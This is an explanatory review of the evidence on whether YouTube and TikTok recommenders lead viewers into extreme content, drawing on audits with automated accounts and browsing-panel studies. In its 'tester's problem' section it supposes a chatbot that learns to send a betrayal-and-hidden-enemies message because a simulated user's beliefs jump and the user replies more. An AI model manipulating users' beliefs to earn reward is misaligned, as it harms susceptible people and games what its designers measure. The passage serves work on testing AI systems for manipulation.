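# Recommender "rabbit hole" radicalization: the evidence, and how much belief change a simulated user should allow

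## The rabbit-hole claim and the question it raises for simulated users

The rabbit-hole claim is that the recommenders on YouTube and similar services, which choose what a user sees next, lead viewers step by step into extreme content and, through it, into extreme beliefs. The claim became widely known in 2018. Researchers have since tested it with automated accounts, browsing records and experiments, and their results disagree. The dispute also matters to developers who now test some AI systems on simulated users before real people use them, because someone has to decide how far a simulated user's beliefs may move.

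### How a recommender ranks items

YouTube has billions of videos to choose from and a screen has room for a few. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, a paper from Google about the system on YouTube, describe four stages that large video recommenders typically go through:

1. Candidate generation picks a short list from the whole stock of videos.
2. A model predicts what this user would do with each candidate, for instance the chance of a click and the watch time after it.
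3. Ranking combines those predictions into a single score and sorts the list by it.
4. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other goals, such as variety.

The simplest ranking score is a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where each s is a predicted behavior and each w is a weight that the company tunes. Other platforms use similar methods. Meta says it predicts, among other things, how likely users are to comment on a post, and orders posts by a combined relevance score. PPC Land, a trade publication, listed 15 predicted reactions in the code that X released in 2026, including favorites, replies, blocks and reports.

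YouTube moved from a hand-built formula to one that looks further ahead. In the version that Wu and colleagues describe for a single objective, the system orders videos by

p(click) / [p(click) + p(leave)] × lift

Here p(click) is the chance that the user clicks the video on reaching it in the list, and p(leave) is the chance that the user gives up on the list at that point. Lift is the predicted future reward if the user clicks, minus the predicted future reward if the user leaves. Suppose video A has a click chance of 0.10, a leave chance of 0.10 and a lift of 4, so its score is 2. Video B has a click chance of 0.04, a leave chance of 0.06 and a lift of 10, so its score is 4. The system ranks B first, although users click it less than half as often.

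No term in this formula measures what the viewer believes. But lift includes what the viewer does later on the platform, so a video that turned casual viewers into devoted ones would score well regardless of its effect on their opinions. This follows from how the objective is defined and is not evidence that YouTube's system ever gained in this way. Wu and colleagues also train on the past few days of viewing, so the calculation would mostly leave out a change of mind over many months.

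YouTube has changed how it measures the success of its recommendations. In a 2021 post, YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building the system, wrote that the company added watch time to clicks as a measure in 2012 and that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Only videos rated four or five stars count toward what the company calls "valued watch time", and a model predicts the ratings of viewers who don't respond. "Engagement" in the rabbit-hole debate therefore refers to several different measures, and a criticism of the 2012 system may not apply to a later one.

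What people watch then affects what is recommended. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes the general loop, in which users' choices shape the data that recommenders train on, and the trained models influence users' next choices. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example, a language model now in production at YouTube that learns from watch histories to predict the next video a user will click. The loop also operates for each person. According to its help page, YouTube relies mainly on watch history to fill the homepage and mainly on the current video to suggest what plays next.

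Such a loop does not necessarily narrow what people see. In the simulated online store of *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, the loop broadened what individual customers bought while concentrating total demand on fewer products. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a loop narrows what a viewer watches, and whether the narrower selection is also more extreme.

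### Where the claim came from

The best-known version of the claim comes from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's New York Times opinion article *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), which said YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century." Tufekci recalled watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies in 2016 to check some quotations, after which YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account, watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and soon received left-leaning conspiracy videos. She found a similar pattern outside politics, where videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

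She attributed this to Google's business of selling attention to advertisers. The recommender selects whatever holds attention, and that was apparently content more extreme than what people started with. She also argued that viewers adjust their tastes to what they get and then ask for more of it, like diners in a restaurant that keeps serving sugar and fat.

This was thin evidence for a large conclusion. In the Fortune article *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, Morris (2018) called the exercise informal and unscientific. Tufekci herself wrote that good data were hard to come by. She relied on a Wall Street Journal investigation that had reached similar conclusions with help from Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who had worked on the recommender.

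The following year, the reporter Kevin Roose told the story of a young man named Caleb Cain in The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Roose also reported that YouTube had introduced reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. A Google researcher, Minmin Chen, had told a conference that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar content. A YouTube spokesman confirmed the use of reinforcement learning but said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by offsetting a bias toward popular videos. Company officials told Roose that in internal tests, people who watched one extreme video received more moderate recommendations afterward, on average, which is the reverse of a rabbit hole. They declined to share the data.

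YouTube's public defense partly answered a claim Tufekci had not made. In March 2019, TheWrap reported, product chief Neal Mohan called it "purely a myth" that the company deliberately promotes radical videos, but Tufekci had expressly ruled out a plot by engineers. Goodrow's later reply addressed the mechanism more directly. He wrote that YouTube had seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and that demoting salacious, tabloid-style content had raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. If so, a recommender gains nothing by pushing extreme material at everyone. But recommendations are personalized, and the more careful versions of the rabbit-hole claim are about the very small portion of viewers who, Goodrow also wrote, are satisfied by borderline content.

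A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that leads a viewer deeper into one kind of content. Researchers disagree on whether the content must also become more extreme. A radicalization pathway is a series of recommendations or views in which the content steadily becomes more extreme. A viewer who starts with jogging videos and is recommended more and more running videos is in a rabbit hole by the looser definition, but not on a radicalization pathway.

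### What YouTube changed in 2019

On January 25, 2019, a day after BuzzFeed published a feature on the subject, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content (Kelleher, 2019, *Up Next*). The term covered both videos that came close to breaking YouTube's rules and harmful misinformation, such as phony cures for serious illnesses. Ratings from human evaluators would help train the recommender. The change applied to under 1% of videos and began in the United States. The affected videos stayed up, and people could still find them through search or get them as recommendations if they subscribed to the channel.

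In June, YouTube (2019) reported that views of such content from recommendations had dropped by over 50% in the United States, and in the same post it banned videos that promote supremacist ideologies. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported more than 30 changes since January and a 70% average drop in US watch time of such content from "non-subscribed recommendations." The 70% figure compares a four-week average from September and October 2019 with the January level.

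The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts views and the other watch time, and the 70% excludes recommendations from channels the viewer already subscribes to. Both also depend on how YouTube itself sorts videos into borderline and acceptable, so a harmful video that its classifiers missed would presumably be neither demoted nor counted. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, wrote that nobody had independently evaluated the company's claims using data on what people actually did.

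The date of a study's data matters a good deal because Tufekci's complaint was about the recommender before January 2019. If a study finds few rabbit holes in 2020, she may have been wrong, or the company may have fixed what she had seen.

### Four links in one claim

"YouTube radicalizes people" packs four statements into one:

1. The recommender offers some viewers more extreme items than the ones they began with.
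2. Those viewers watch the items.
3. Watching changes what they believe.
4. Some of them act on the new beliefs, for example by joining a movement or committing violence.

Each link can hold while the next one fails. After Tufekci watched a few Trump rallies, YouTube recommended Holocaust denial to her, which is evidence for the first link, at least for one account in 2016. But she wasn't radicalized, and went on to warn people about YouTube. An observer who had only the list of recommendations would have recorded a radicalization pathway anyway. Watching can also fail to change beliefs. Cain watched white nationalist channels but told The New York Times that he never accepted their most extreme views.

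If heavy viewers of extremist channels hold extremist beliefs, that also doesn't show that the videos produced those beliefs, since the viewers may have held them already and sought out the videos as a result.

Research methods differ in which links they can test. An audit tests a recommender from outside by recording what it offers in response to controlled behavior. Many audits use sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate viewers but have no beliefs to change. A panel study follows the same real people over time through their browsing, survey answers or both. Browsing data alone can show what people watch. To study the third link, researchers also need a measure of belief shift, the change in a person's stated belief on a named scale between two moments, and some way to tell what caused it.

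### The tester's problem

The third link matters most to people who test AI systems for manipulation, and their problem takes a few more definitions.

A policy is the rule, usually learned, by which an AI system picks its next action or message. For the YouTube ranker, Wu and colleagues define it as a mapping from the current state (the user plus the candidate videos) to a probability for each possible ordering of those videos. For a chatbot the action is the next message. Reward is the number the system receives after each action, and training pushes the policy toward the largest expected total,

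J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designers choose what earns reward. The policy may then find ways of earning it that they did not foresee.

Trying an unfinished policy on the public is slow and can do harm, so developers may instead use a simulated user, a program that stands in for a person when a policy is trained or tested. The program may be a language model instructed to play a certain character, or a few equations that update a number called "belief" after each message.

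Suppose a company trains a chatbot by rewarding it for every reply it gets from a simulated user. The simulated user starts as a political moderate, at 50 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). During training, the chatbot happens to send a message about betrayal and hidden enemies. Within one session the simulated user moves to 95, and from then on it replies three times as often. The extra replies increase the chatbot's reward, so it learns to send the message again.

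The simulation now contains a manipulation incentive, meaning that a policy earns more reward by changing or exploiting its users than by serving them. The tester cannot tell from the log whether the same incentive exists outside the simulation.

The jump from 50 to 95 may be a simulator artifact, meaning a response that no real person would give and that a policy can exploit. For instance, a language model playing a moderate might give in to any confident argument because its training made it agreeable. In that case, the policy is exploiting a bug in the simulated user, and it makes sense to fix the bug, perhaps by limiting how far the user's beliefs can move in a session, and rerun the test.

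Or the message may exploit a real human weakness. Some people are susceptible users, whom a given influence moves far more than it moves most people, and the program may have imitated one of them correctly. A limit on belief shifts would then remove the result the company ran the test to find. The policy would pass, and real susceptible users would receive the message.

The choice is harder when such a change is rare. YouTube had about two billion monthly users in 2019. If one in 100,000 of them could undergo a change like the simulated one, that would be 20,000 people, yet a study of 1,000 randomly chosen participants would have about a 1% chance of including one. A small average effect in such a study therefore would not rule out the existence of such people. A documented case of drastic change shows that such a change can happen, but not how often or whether the messages caused it. If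 every simulated user reacts as the most fragile person on record did, testers will focus on dangers that few or no real users face, and may reject policies that would have served people well.

The tester still has to decide how large a belief shift a simulated user should be able to undergo, over how short a time, and in what share of the simulated population.

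## Audits with crawlers and automated accounts

Tufekci's 2016 exercise was a small audit. Since 2019, researchers have used software to run far larger ones. Some researchers report a path into white nationalism, while others report that the recommender pulls people back toward the center.

### How an audit works

An audit usually has four steps:

1. Researchers label the content. They sort channels or videos into categories such as mainstream news, conspiracy theory and white nationalism, because a raw list of recommendations doesn't show which ones are extreme.
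2. They decide what viewing history the visitor will have. A crawler, a program that opens pages and records what is on them, may arrive with none. A sock puppet may first watch 100 conservative videos, so that the recommender has something to go on.
3. The program moves through the site by a fixed rule, such as always playing the top suggestion. A human viewer's choices would mix personal taste into the results.
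4. The researchers score what appears. They may count how many recommendations come from extreme channels, or check whether that share grows with each step.

The viewing history given to an automated account can reverse an audit's finding. Suppose 1,000 people watch an interview with a controversial politician. Afterward, 950 of them watch mainstream news, and the other 50, who already follow white nationalist channels, watch a video from one of those channels. For a crawler with no history, the best prediction is mainstream news. A sock puppet trained on white nationalist videos resembles the 50, so the recommender may show it another white nationalist video. In that case, the team using the crawler would report that YouTube steers viewers toward the mainstream, and the team using the sock puppet would report that it steers them toward extremism, even though both recorded the same recommender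 correctly.

Training can also fail without anyone noticing. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), sock puppets passively watched many partisan election videos, but that alone did not give them a meaningfully political feed. The researchers then added active searches to the training and checked each account's feed for the intended leaning. A team that skips this check may report that a recommender is neutral when it has not learned the account's intended preferences.

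### Two audits without a viewing history

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) sorted 349 channels into four groups. The 84 Alt-right channels promoted fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate. The 112 Alt-lite channels denied being white supremacist but often flirted with white supremacist ideas. Another 85 belonged to the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and gender. The other 68 were media channels, included for comparison. Two of the authors labeled most of the political channels by hand, agreeing on about 76% and settling the rest by discussion.

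Between May and July 2019, without logging in, the team recorded 2,474,044 video recommendations, which YouTube shows next to a video, and 14,283 channel recommendations, which it showed at the time on a channel's page. They used these records to build a graph in which each arrow from channel A to channel B is weighted by the share of A's recommendations that pointed to B. A simulated visitor started at a random channel, with popular channels more likely, and followed five arrows, each chosen at random according to its weight. The team ran this simulation 10,000 times for each starting group.

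When the walks followed channel recommendations, about 4% of those that began on an Alt-lite channel reached an Alt-right channel within five steps. About 1.5% of those that began on an Intellectual Dark Web channel did, although 25% reached an Alt-lite channel. When the walks followed video recommendations, only about 0.05% of those that began on an Alt-lite channel reached an Alt-right one. Even that figure is probably too high, because the walks excluded recommendations to channels outside the dataset, which made up more than three quarters of all video recommendations.

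The rabbit-hole claim is mainly about which video is recommended next. In mid-2019, those recommendations almost never led a visitor with no history to Alt-right content. Recommendations on channel pages led there more often.

The paper is better known for its evidence about people. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected over 72 million comments and tracked users who at first commented only on the milder channels. Of those who commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017 and whom the team could still follow in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, commented on an Alt-right video that year. The rate was usually less than half that for users who had commented only on media channels. The team could trace roughly 40% of the Alt-right commenters in 2018 back to a time when they commented only on the milder political channels.

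So a real audience did move from milder to more extreme channels, or at least began to comment there. Someone who first commented on an Alt-right video in 2018 may have watched such videos silently for years. Comments also don't show how a person found the video, which could have been through a recommendation, a search or a link from another site. In an appendix, the team ran the test in reverse, starting from Alt-right commenters, and found that similar proportions went on to comment in the milder communities and on the media channels, so movement between these audiences was not all in one direction.

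It is also unclear how well commenters represent viewers. Critics pointed out that the most popular video of the psychologist Jordan Peterson had 4.7 million views but only ten thousand comments. Some people also comment to provoke. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues partly addressed this second concern by reading 900 randomly chosen comments from the three political groups. They found only five that could be read as criticism of the video they were posted on.

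When he presented the work in January 2020, Manoel Horta Ribeiro agreed that it was very hard to blame the radicalization on YouTube or its recommender, according to Tubefilter (2020), a trade publication about online video. But in an earlier blog post, Horta Ribeiro (2019) had warned against concluding that the paper cleared the recommender, since the team could not test personalized recommendations or earlier versions of the system.

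The critics who raised the point about Peterson were Mark Ledwich, a software engineer, and Anna Zaitsev, a researcher at Berkeley. Their own audit, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2020), in *Algorithmic extremism*, covered 816 channels, most with more than 10,000 subscribers and all with a substantial share of political content. The two authors and a volunteer labeled the channels with 18 tags, such as "Partisan Left", "Conspiracy" and "White Identitarian", and a channel received a tag when at least two of the three agreed. Their program then recorded recommendations daily, again with no viewing history. To estimate how often people saw each recommendation, they used this formula:

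impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × views of A × 10

The 10 stands for the top ten suggestions beside each video. If a video has 1,000 views and 5% of its recommendations point to B, the estimate is 500 impressions.

Ledwich and Zaitsev found that mainstream outlets gained the most from YouTube's recommendations. On center and left mainstream channels, 51% of recommendations stayed within that group, 18.2% went to the Partisan Left and 11% went to the Partisan Right. Fox News received more than half of the Partisan Right's share. White Identitarian and Conspiracy channels got almost no traffic from recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

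Part of that conclusion rests on net flows between groups, which can hide what happens to individual viewers. Suppose mainstream videos have 1,000,000 views and extreme videos have 10,000, with ten recommendations per view. If 0.05% of the recommendations on mainstream videos point to extreme ones, mainstream viewers see 5,000 recommendations for extreme videos. If 80% of the recommendations on extreme videos point to mainstream ones, viewers of extreme videos see 80,000 recommendations for mainstream videos and 20,000 for other extreme videos. The net flow is strongly toward mainstream videos, even though both groups were recommended extreme ones.

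The more serious criticism was that the study collected recommendations without any watch history. Quartz reported that after a draft appeared in December 2019, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the design rested on a flawed premise. In *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, Sancho McCann called the data valuable but rewrote the abstract so that every conclusion applied only to new, anonymous users, which is about what the data support. Ledwich and Zaitsev had assumed that logged-in users would not see drastically different recommendations, although they also wrote that they had seen recommendations become more specific with each video watched.

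Some critics overstated the limits of logged-out audits. A recommender can respond to the video on the screen even when it knows nothing about the viewer, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had found some paths to the Alt-right without logging in, but Tubefilter (2019) wrote that the algorithm was "literally incapable" of leading a logged-out user to increasingly radical content. In an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, Ledwich reasonably replied that much of the research cited in support of the radicalization theory also used anonymous data.

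The two teams got very similar results for video recommendations. Neither found much of a path from milder videos to white nationalist ones. The papers became known as opposites largely because Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also studied channel recommendations and commenters, and because Ledwich and Zaitsev drew a conclusion about all users from the recommendations shown to a visitor with no watch history.

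### Audits with trained accounts

*Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, an early audit with personalized accounts, compared YouTube, Reddit and Gab (a social network popular with the far right) after its accounts had interacted with far-right material. Only YouTube amplified extreme and fringe content, which suggested that the earlier crawlers had missed some amplification there.

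The largest test with trained accounts was *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), which ran 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, from one of five categories ranging from very left to very right. The sock puppets weren't signed in to Google accounts, but YouTube can still use a logged-out viewer's history to personalize recommendations through cookies, the small files a browser stores.

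To place a video on the political scale, the team looked at who had shared it on Twitter and which well-known politicians and commentators those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video's slant is (R − L)/(R + L), where R is the number of right-wing figures followed by the people who tweeted it and L is the number of left-wing figures they followed. The scale runs from −1 to +1. If they followed 45 right-wing and 5 left-wing figures, the slant is 40/50, or 0.8. The team classed videos at 0.6 or above as "very right".

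Training had a strong effect on the homepage. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right sock puppets, and a very-left video for 58% of the very-left ones. Each sock puppet then started from one video and followed the "up next" suggestions for 20 steps. Over those steps, the average slant of very-right videos shown to very-right accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and the corresponding average on the left moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Haroon and colleagues considered these shifts too small to matter much.

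The measure limits what that result can show in two ways. The averages include only videos from the account's own category, so on the right they had to fall between 0.6 and 1, whatever else was on the trail. And the slant reflects who shares a video, which may not match how extreme its content is, so a Republican campaign speech and a white nationalist lecture could both score 0.8.

The team therefore also used a list of 4,150 "problematic" channels, drawn from earlier studies. The share of recommendations pointing to them rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. At least one such recommendation appeared for 36.1% of all sock puppets and 40% of the very-right ones. Small chances add up over a long session, so a viewer with a 2% chance at each of 20 steps has about a 33% chance of at least one encounter. The share fell after the tenth step, probably because later recommendations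 led to channels that nobody had labeled. The earlier studies' lists covered 37.9% of the channels at the first step but only 21.6% at the twentieth.

A smaller audit with more realistic equipment reached a more reassuring result. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, ran 360 bots on real phones in December 2022 and January 2023. Each bot had a new Google account and its own phone number. There were 60 bots for each of six political personas: Far Left, Left, Center, Anti-Woke, Right and Far Right.

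Before any training, only 3% of the homepage recommendations were about news and politics. Of those, 51% were Center, 42% Left and 6% Right, with almost nothing from either extreme. Each bot then watched 30 videos that matched its persona. After a single Far Right video, 50% of the labeled recommendations were also Far Right, and many of the rest were Right. Bots that watched Right videos got almost no Far Right recommendations.

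Next, the bots switched to another category for 30 videos, and the researchers counted how many it took before recommendations from the new category permanently outnumbered those from the old one. Leaving the Far Right took 1.2 videos on average. Entering it took 29 videos from the Far Left, and 30 videos weren't enough from the other four categories. Finally, each bot watched 30 videos in a row, choosing the top recommendation on its homepage each time. The Center attracted and kept the most bots, and the two extremes the fewest.

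This is good evidence against a general slide toward extremism on YouTube at the end of 2022. It is weaker evidence about committed viewers, because by the final stage each bot had watched 30 videos from one category and 30 from another, sometimes from opposite ends of politics, and few people have a history like that. The 50% figure shows that someone who watched one Far Right video could expect more of them. That is a rabbit hole in the looser sense of the term, even though the recommendations did not become more extreme.

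### TikTok, YouTube Shorts and X

Most recent audits examine short videos, where the app chooses nearly everything a user sees. The most prominent is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature by a team that includes several of the researchers from the 360-bot study. The team ran 323 sock puppets in the 27 weeks around the election. *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. Bots placed virtually in New York, Texas and Georgia watched up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican creators, a minute each, and then the first ten seconds of whatever TikTok recommended. Language models classified 40,264 transcripts.

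Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that agreed with their party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Most of the skew came from anti-Democratic videos shown to Democratic accounts, which is nearly the opposite of an echo chamber. The study measured partisan slant but not extremity, so these videos may or may not have been extreme.

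A later TikTok audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found a tilt in the other direction. It used 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, with a language model choosing which videos each account would watch, like and bookmark for up to about an hour a day. Four accounts that liked left-wing and right-wing videos equally received far more left-wing ones, and the imbalance grew slightly over nine days. The authors suggest that events in the United States at the time may partly explain this. The result shows how much such findings depend on when the audit is run, though four accounts in one month are weak evidence about TikTok's politics.

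Pecher and colleagues trained eight accounts on each of four subjects, then let them watch cooking videos as well whenever TikTok offered some. Over 15 days, the accounts trained on US politics received 5,117 political videos. The flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their subject, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts 6, as cooking gradually took over their feeds. The researchers conclude that TikTok suppresses subjects prone to misinformation, which seems plausible. But the accounts liked every cooking video, and a real conspiracy enthusiast might have skipped them all. The audit tracked subject and stance, so it can't show whether the political videos became more extreme.

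Pecher and colleagues cite a large audit of YouTube Shorts videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, in which recommendations quickly moved toward entertainment and other non-political subjects. The main recent example on X is a 2025 study by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that they ran 120 sock puppets during the 2024 election, and that right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure to users who did not follow them. These two findings concern topic and partisan slant, respectively. The nearest thing to a recent test of extremity is another TikTok study that Pecher and colleagues summarize, which found that the app drifted toward far-right content even when users did not seek it out.

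### Why the audits disagree

The four main YouTube audits differ in almost every choice their authors had to make:

| Audit | Recommendations recorded | Viewing history | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | May to July 2019 | None | Chance of reaching Alt-right channels in five steps | About 4% from the Alt-lite by channel recommendations, 0.05% by video |
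| Ledwich and Zaitsev | 2019 | None | Flows of recommendations between groups of channels | Mainstream outlets gain, extreme channels lose |
| Haroon and colleagues | Before the paper's publication in 2023 | 100 videos of one leaning | Early and late steps of the same trail | Slant barely changes, problematic channels rise from 1.2% to 2.5% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | December 2022 to January 2023 | 30 videos, then 30 of another leaning | Political category before and after | Most movement is toward the center |

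Channel labels alone can change a study's result. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues classified Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian commentator, as Alt-lite, while Ledwich and Zaitsev tagged him White Identitarian, their most extreme racial category. His channel had 193 million views, about three times as many as any channel on the Alt-right list. A recommendation from a Jordan Peterson video to one of Molyneux's therefore counts as a move between two milder groups in the first study but as a move to white nationalism in the second.

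Joe Rogan's podcast is an even more awkward case. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put it in the Intellectual Dark Web, while Ledwich and Zaitsev put it in the "Anti-SJW" group, critics of social justice activism. Haroon and colleagues adopted both categories and counted them as problematic, along with "Religious Conservative" and "Socialist". In the 360-bot study, Rogan was in the Anti-Woke category, one step from the Center. Haroon and colleagues' 2.5% therefore includes a good deal of content that many viewers would not call extreme, and is not the share of white nationalist or QAnon videos.

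Differences in training explain some of the remaining disagreement between audits, though trained accounts do not always get more extreme recommendations than untrained ones. Haroon and colleagues trained their sock puppets on politicians, news outlets and well-known commentators, so a very-right account resembles a loyal conservative news viewer more than a follower of the white nationalist Richard Spencer. The accounts in *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* had interacted with far-right material itself, which may be why that audit found amplification.

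None of the four audits can test what Tufekci saw, because every recommendation in the table is from after YouTube's announcement of January 2019. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues were still collecting when the June ban came. The comments go back far enough, but they don't include the recommendations that people saw at the time. Channel labels also go out of date. The 360-bot study used categories from the two earlier audits to score what YouTube offered in late 2022, so an extreme channel founded after those audits would have had no label.

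Studies disagree about YouTube's political bias partly because they use different baselines for what counts as neutral. Haroon and colleagues found that even their centrist sock puppets got right or very-right videos in 44% of first recommendations, and concluded that YouTube favors the right. Ibrahim and colleagues compared recommendations with the mix of 11.5 million labeled videos and concluded that YouTube favors the left. Their Left category included late-night talk shows. Haroon's team scored individual videos by their audience on Twitter, while Ibrahim's team used labels for whole channels. Neither result settles whether YouTube has a political lean.

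The four audits' findings on extreme content are more similar than their titles suggest. After YouTube's 2019 changes, an ordinary viewer who kept accepting its video recommendations would seldom have reached white nationalist channels. The findings are much less reassuring about someone who already watches such channels.

### Clicks and beliefs

Haroon and colleagues programmed their sock puppets to follow every "up next" suggestion, and they acknowledge that their results show what would happen if users did the same. Real people get bored, search for something else or stop watching. A viewer with an 80% chance of accepting each suggestion has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of accepting ten in a row. Real viewers may also pick the one extreme video from a list of twenty, while a bot that always plays the top suggestion would miss it unless it was listed first. An audit could therefore overstate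 or understate how much extreme content people end up watching. Researchers have tried to get closer to real behavior by pairing bots with real viewing histories and by telling real users which link to click, and others have recorded what people watch without instructions.

Running more sock puppets makes the averages more precise, but it adds no unusual viewers unless someone programs a sock puppet to behave like one. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 sock puppets, but only five political types, all with the same patience and habits.

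Audits can't measure changes in belief either, as the teams behind both the largest YouTube audit and the Nature study say. Talal Rahwan, who co-wrote the Nature study, told Dolan that "we measure exposure, not persuasion." Audits can help someone building a simulated user decide what a recommender would plausibly show it, but they give no estimate of how far its beliefs should then move.

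## Panels that record what real people watch

Panel studies, unlike audits, record what real people choose to watch. Members let a company or research team log their browsing, usually for pay, so researchers can see who watches extreme channels and how they got there. In two American panels, one of them very large, researchers found little sign that YouTube pushed the average viewer toward extreme channels. A third study, the only one of the three to measure changes in belief, also surveyed its members' beliefs twice, a year apart.

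### Four years of desktop browsing

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used browsing records from Nielsen, a company that measures media audiences. The records cover 309,813 Americans who opened YouTube on a desktop computer at least once between January 2016 and December 2019, and who together viewed videos more than 21 million times. Three of those four years came before YouTube's 2019 changes, so the panel covers the period Tufekci complained about.

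Nielsen's desktop panel has about 60,000 members in an average month, and they leave after several months, according to *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*. The study can therefore describe how the audience as a whole changed between 2016 and 2019, but it would miss most individual changes that took a year or two.

The team labeled 974 political channels with the categories used in the two audits that had no viewing history, then merged them into six groups: far left, left, center, anti-woke, right and far right. The anti-woke channels, which include most of the Intellectual Dark Web, have little in common except their opposition to progressive social justice movements. About a fifth of the videos in the log were no longer available, including everything from InfoWars, a conspiracy channel that YouTube had closed. The team trained a program to estimate the category of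 each missing video from what the same viewers had watched and read around that time.

Each month, the team sorted everyone who had watched at least one minute of these channels into six communities by the kind of political video they watched most. The far-right community averaged 0.05% of users and shrank slightly after the end of 2016. Yet far-right channels' share of all watch time on YouTube rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, so a slightly smaller group was watching a good deal more. Anti-woke channels grew faster, from 0.31% to 1.02% of watch time, and also gained viewers. The team estimates that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos in an average month.

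### Three tests of the recommender

Nielsen's log records which pages people opened but not what YouTube recommended on those pages. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore looked for three signs that should appear in the log if the recommender were pushing people toward the far right.

If YouTube creates a taste for far-right material, its users might watch such material there and ignore it elsewhere. The team compared each community's use of news websites with that of YouTube users in general:

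risk ratio = P(uses far-right sites, given membership in the community) ÷ P(uses far-right sites, for a random YouTube user)

The ratio was about 3 for the far-right community and 2.2 for the anti-woke community. People who watched far-right videos also read far-right websites, which suggests they brought their tastes to YouTube, but the comparison doesn't show which came first. Someone who discovered the far right on YouTube in March and was reading its websites by May would raise the ratio as much as someone who had read them for years.

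The second test looked at the page a person had open just before each video. Another YouTube video came before 36% of far-right views, and an outside website came before 41%. The rest began on YouTube's homepage (8%), on a channel's own page (7%), in a search (6%) or elsewhere on the site. A summary of *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* by the lead author's lab, the Computational Social Science Lab, counts the homepage among the routes that point away from the recommender. This is too generous to YouTube, because the recommender also fills the homepage. Adding homepage views to those that followed another video gives about 44% as a rough ceiling for views that came directly from a recommendation. The comparison with mainstream left channels is more persuasive. There, 40% of views followed another video, so the recommender seems to have brought far-right channels no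 larger a share of their views than it brought other channels.

Third, the team checked whether people watched more far-right videos as a session went on. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly from beginning to end, with slightly more near the start. Longer sessions also contained a smaller share of far-right videos, because people who kept watching mostly moved on to videos unrelated to news.

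This last result is good evidence against the common picture of a viewer who starts with a campaign speech and reaches white nationalism in one evening. It is weaker evidence on whether viewers change slowly over many short sessions. Because it is an average, it could also hide a few sessions that did escalate among thousands that drifted toward music or games. The paper acknowledges that its comparison of tastes does not rule out an effect of recommendations on the heaviest viewers.

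### Viewers who moved anyway

Most people stayed in the same community from one month to the next. About 4% of people in the right community were in the far-right community a month later, along with 3% of the far-left community, 2% of the anti-woke and 1% of the center. Meanwhile, about 6% of the far-right community moved to the anti-woke one in a given month, and people who switched sides were more likely to move left than right. The far-right community could therefore take in new members every month without growing.

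A move of this kind can be quite minor. One minute of viewing was enough to place someone in a community, so a person whose only political video in June came from a far-right channel would have belonged to the far-right community that month. The main results held when the team repeated several analyses with stricter definitions.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compared people before and after their first "burst", a session in which they watched several videos of one kind, with similar users who had never watched more than one such video per session. After a first burst of four far-right videos, daily far-right viewing rose by about 31 seconds more than in the matched group (plus or minus 19.5 seconds), or about three hours a year. The increase after a burst of anti-woke videos was almost twice as large. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, because a person may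 watch four far-right videos in a row out of a growing interest in them.

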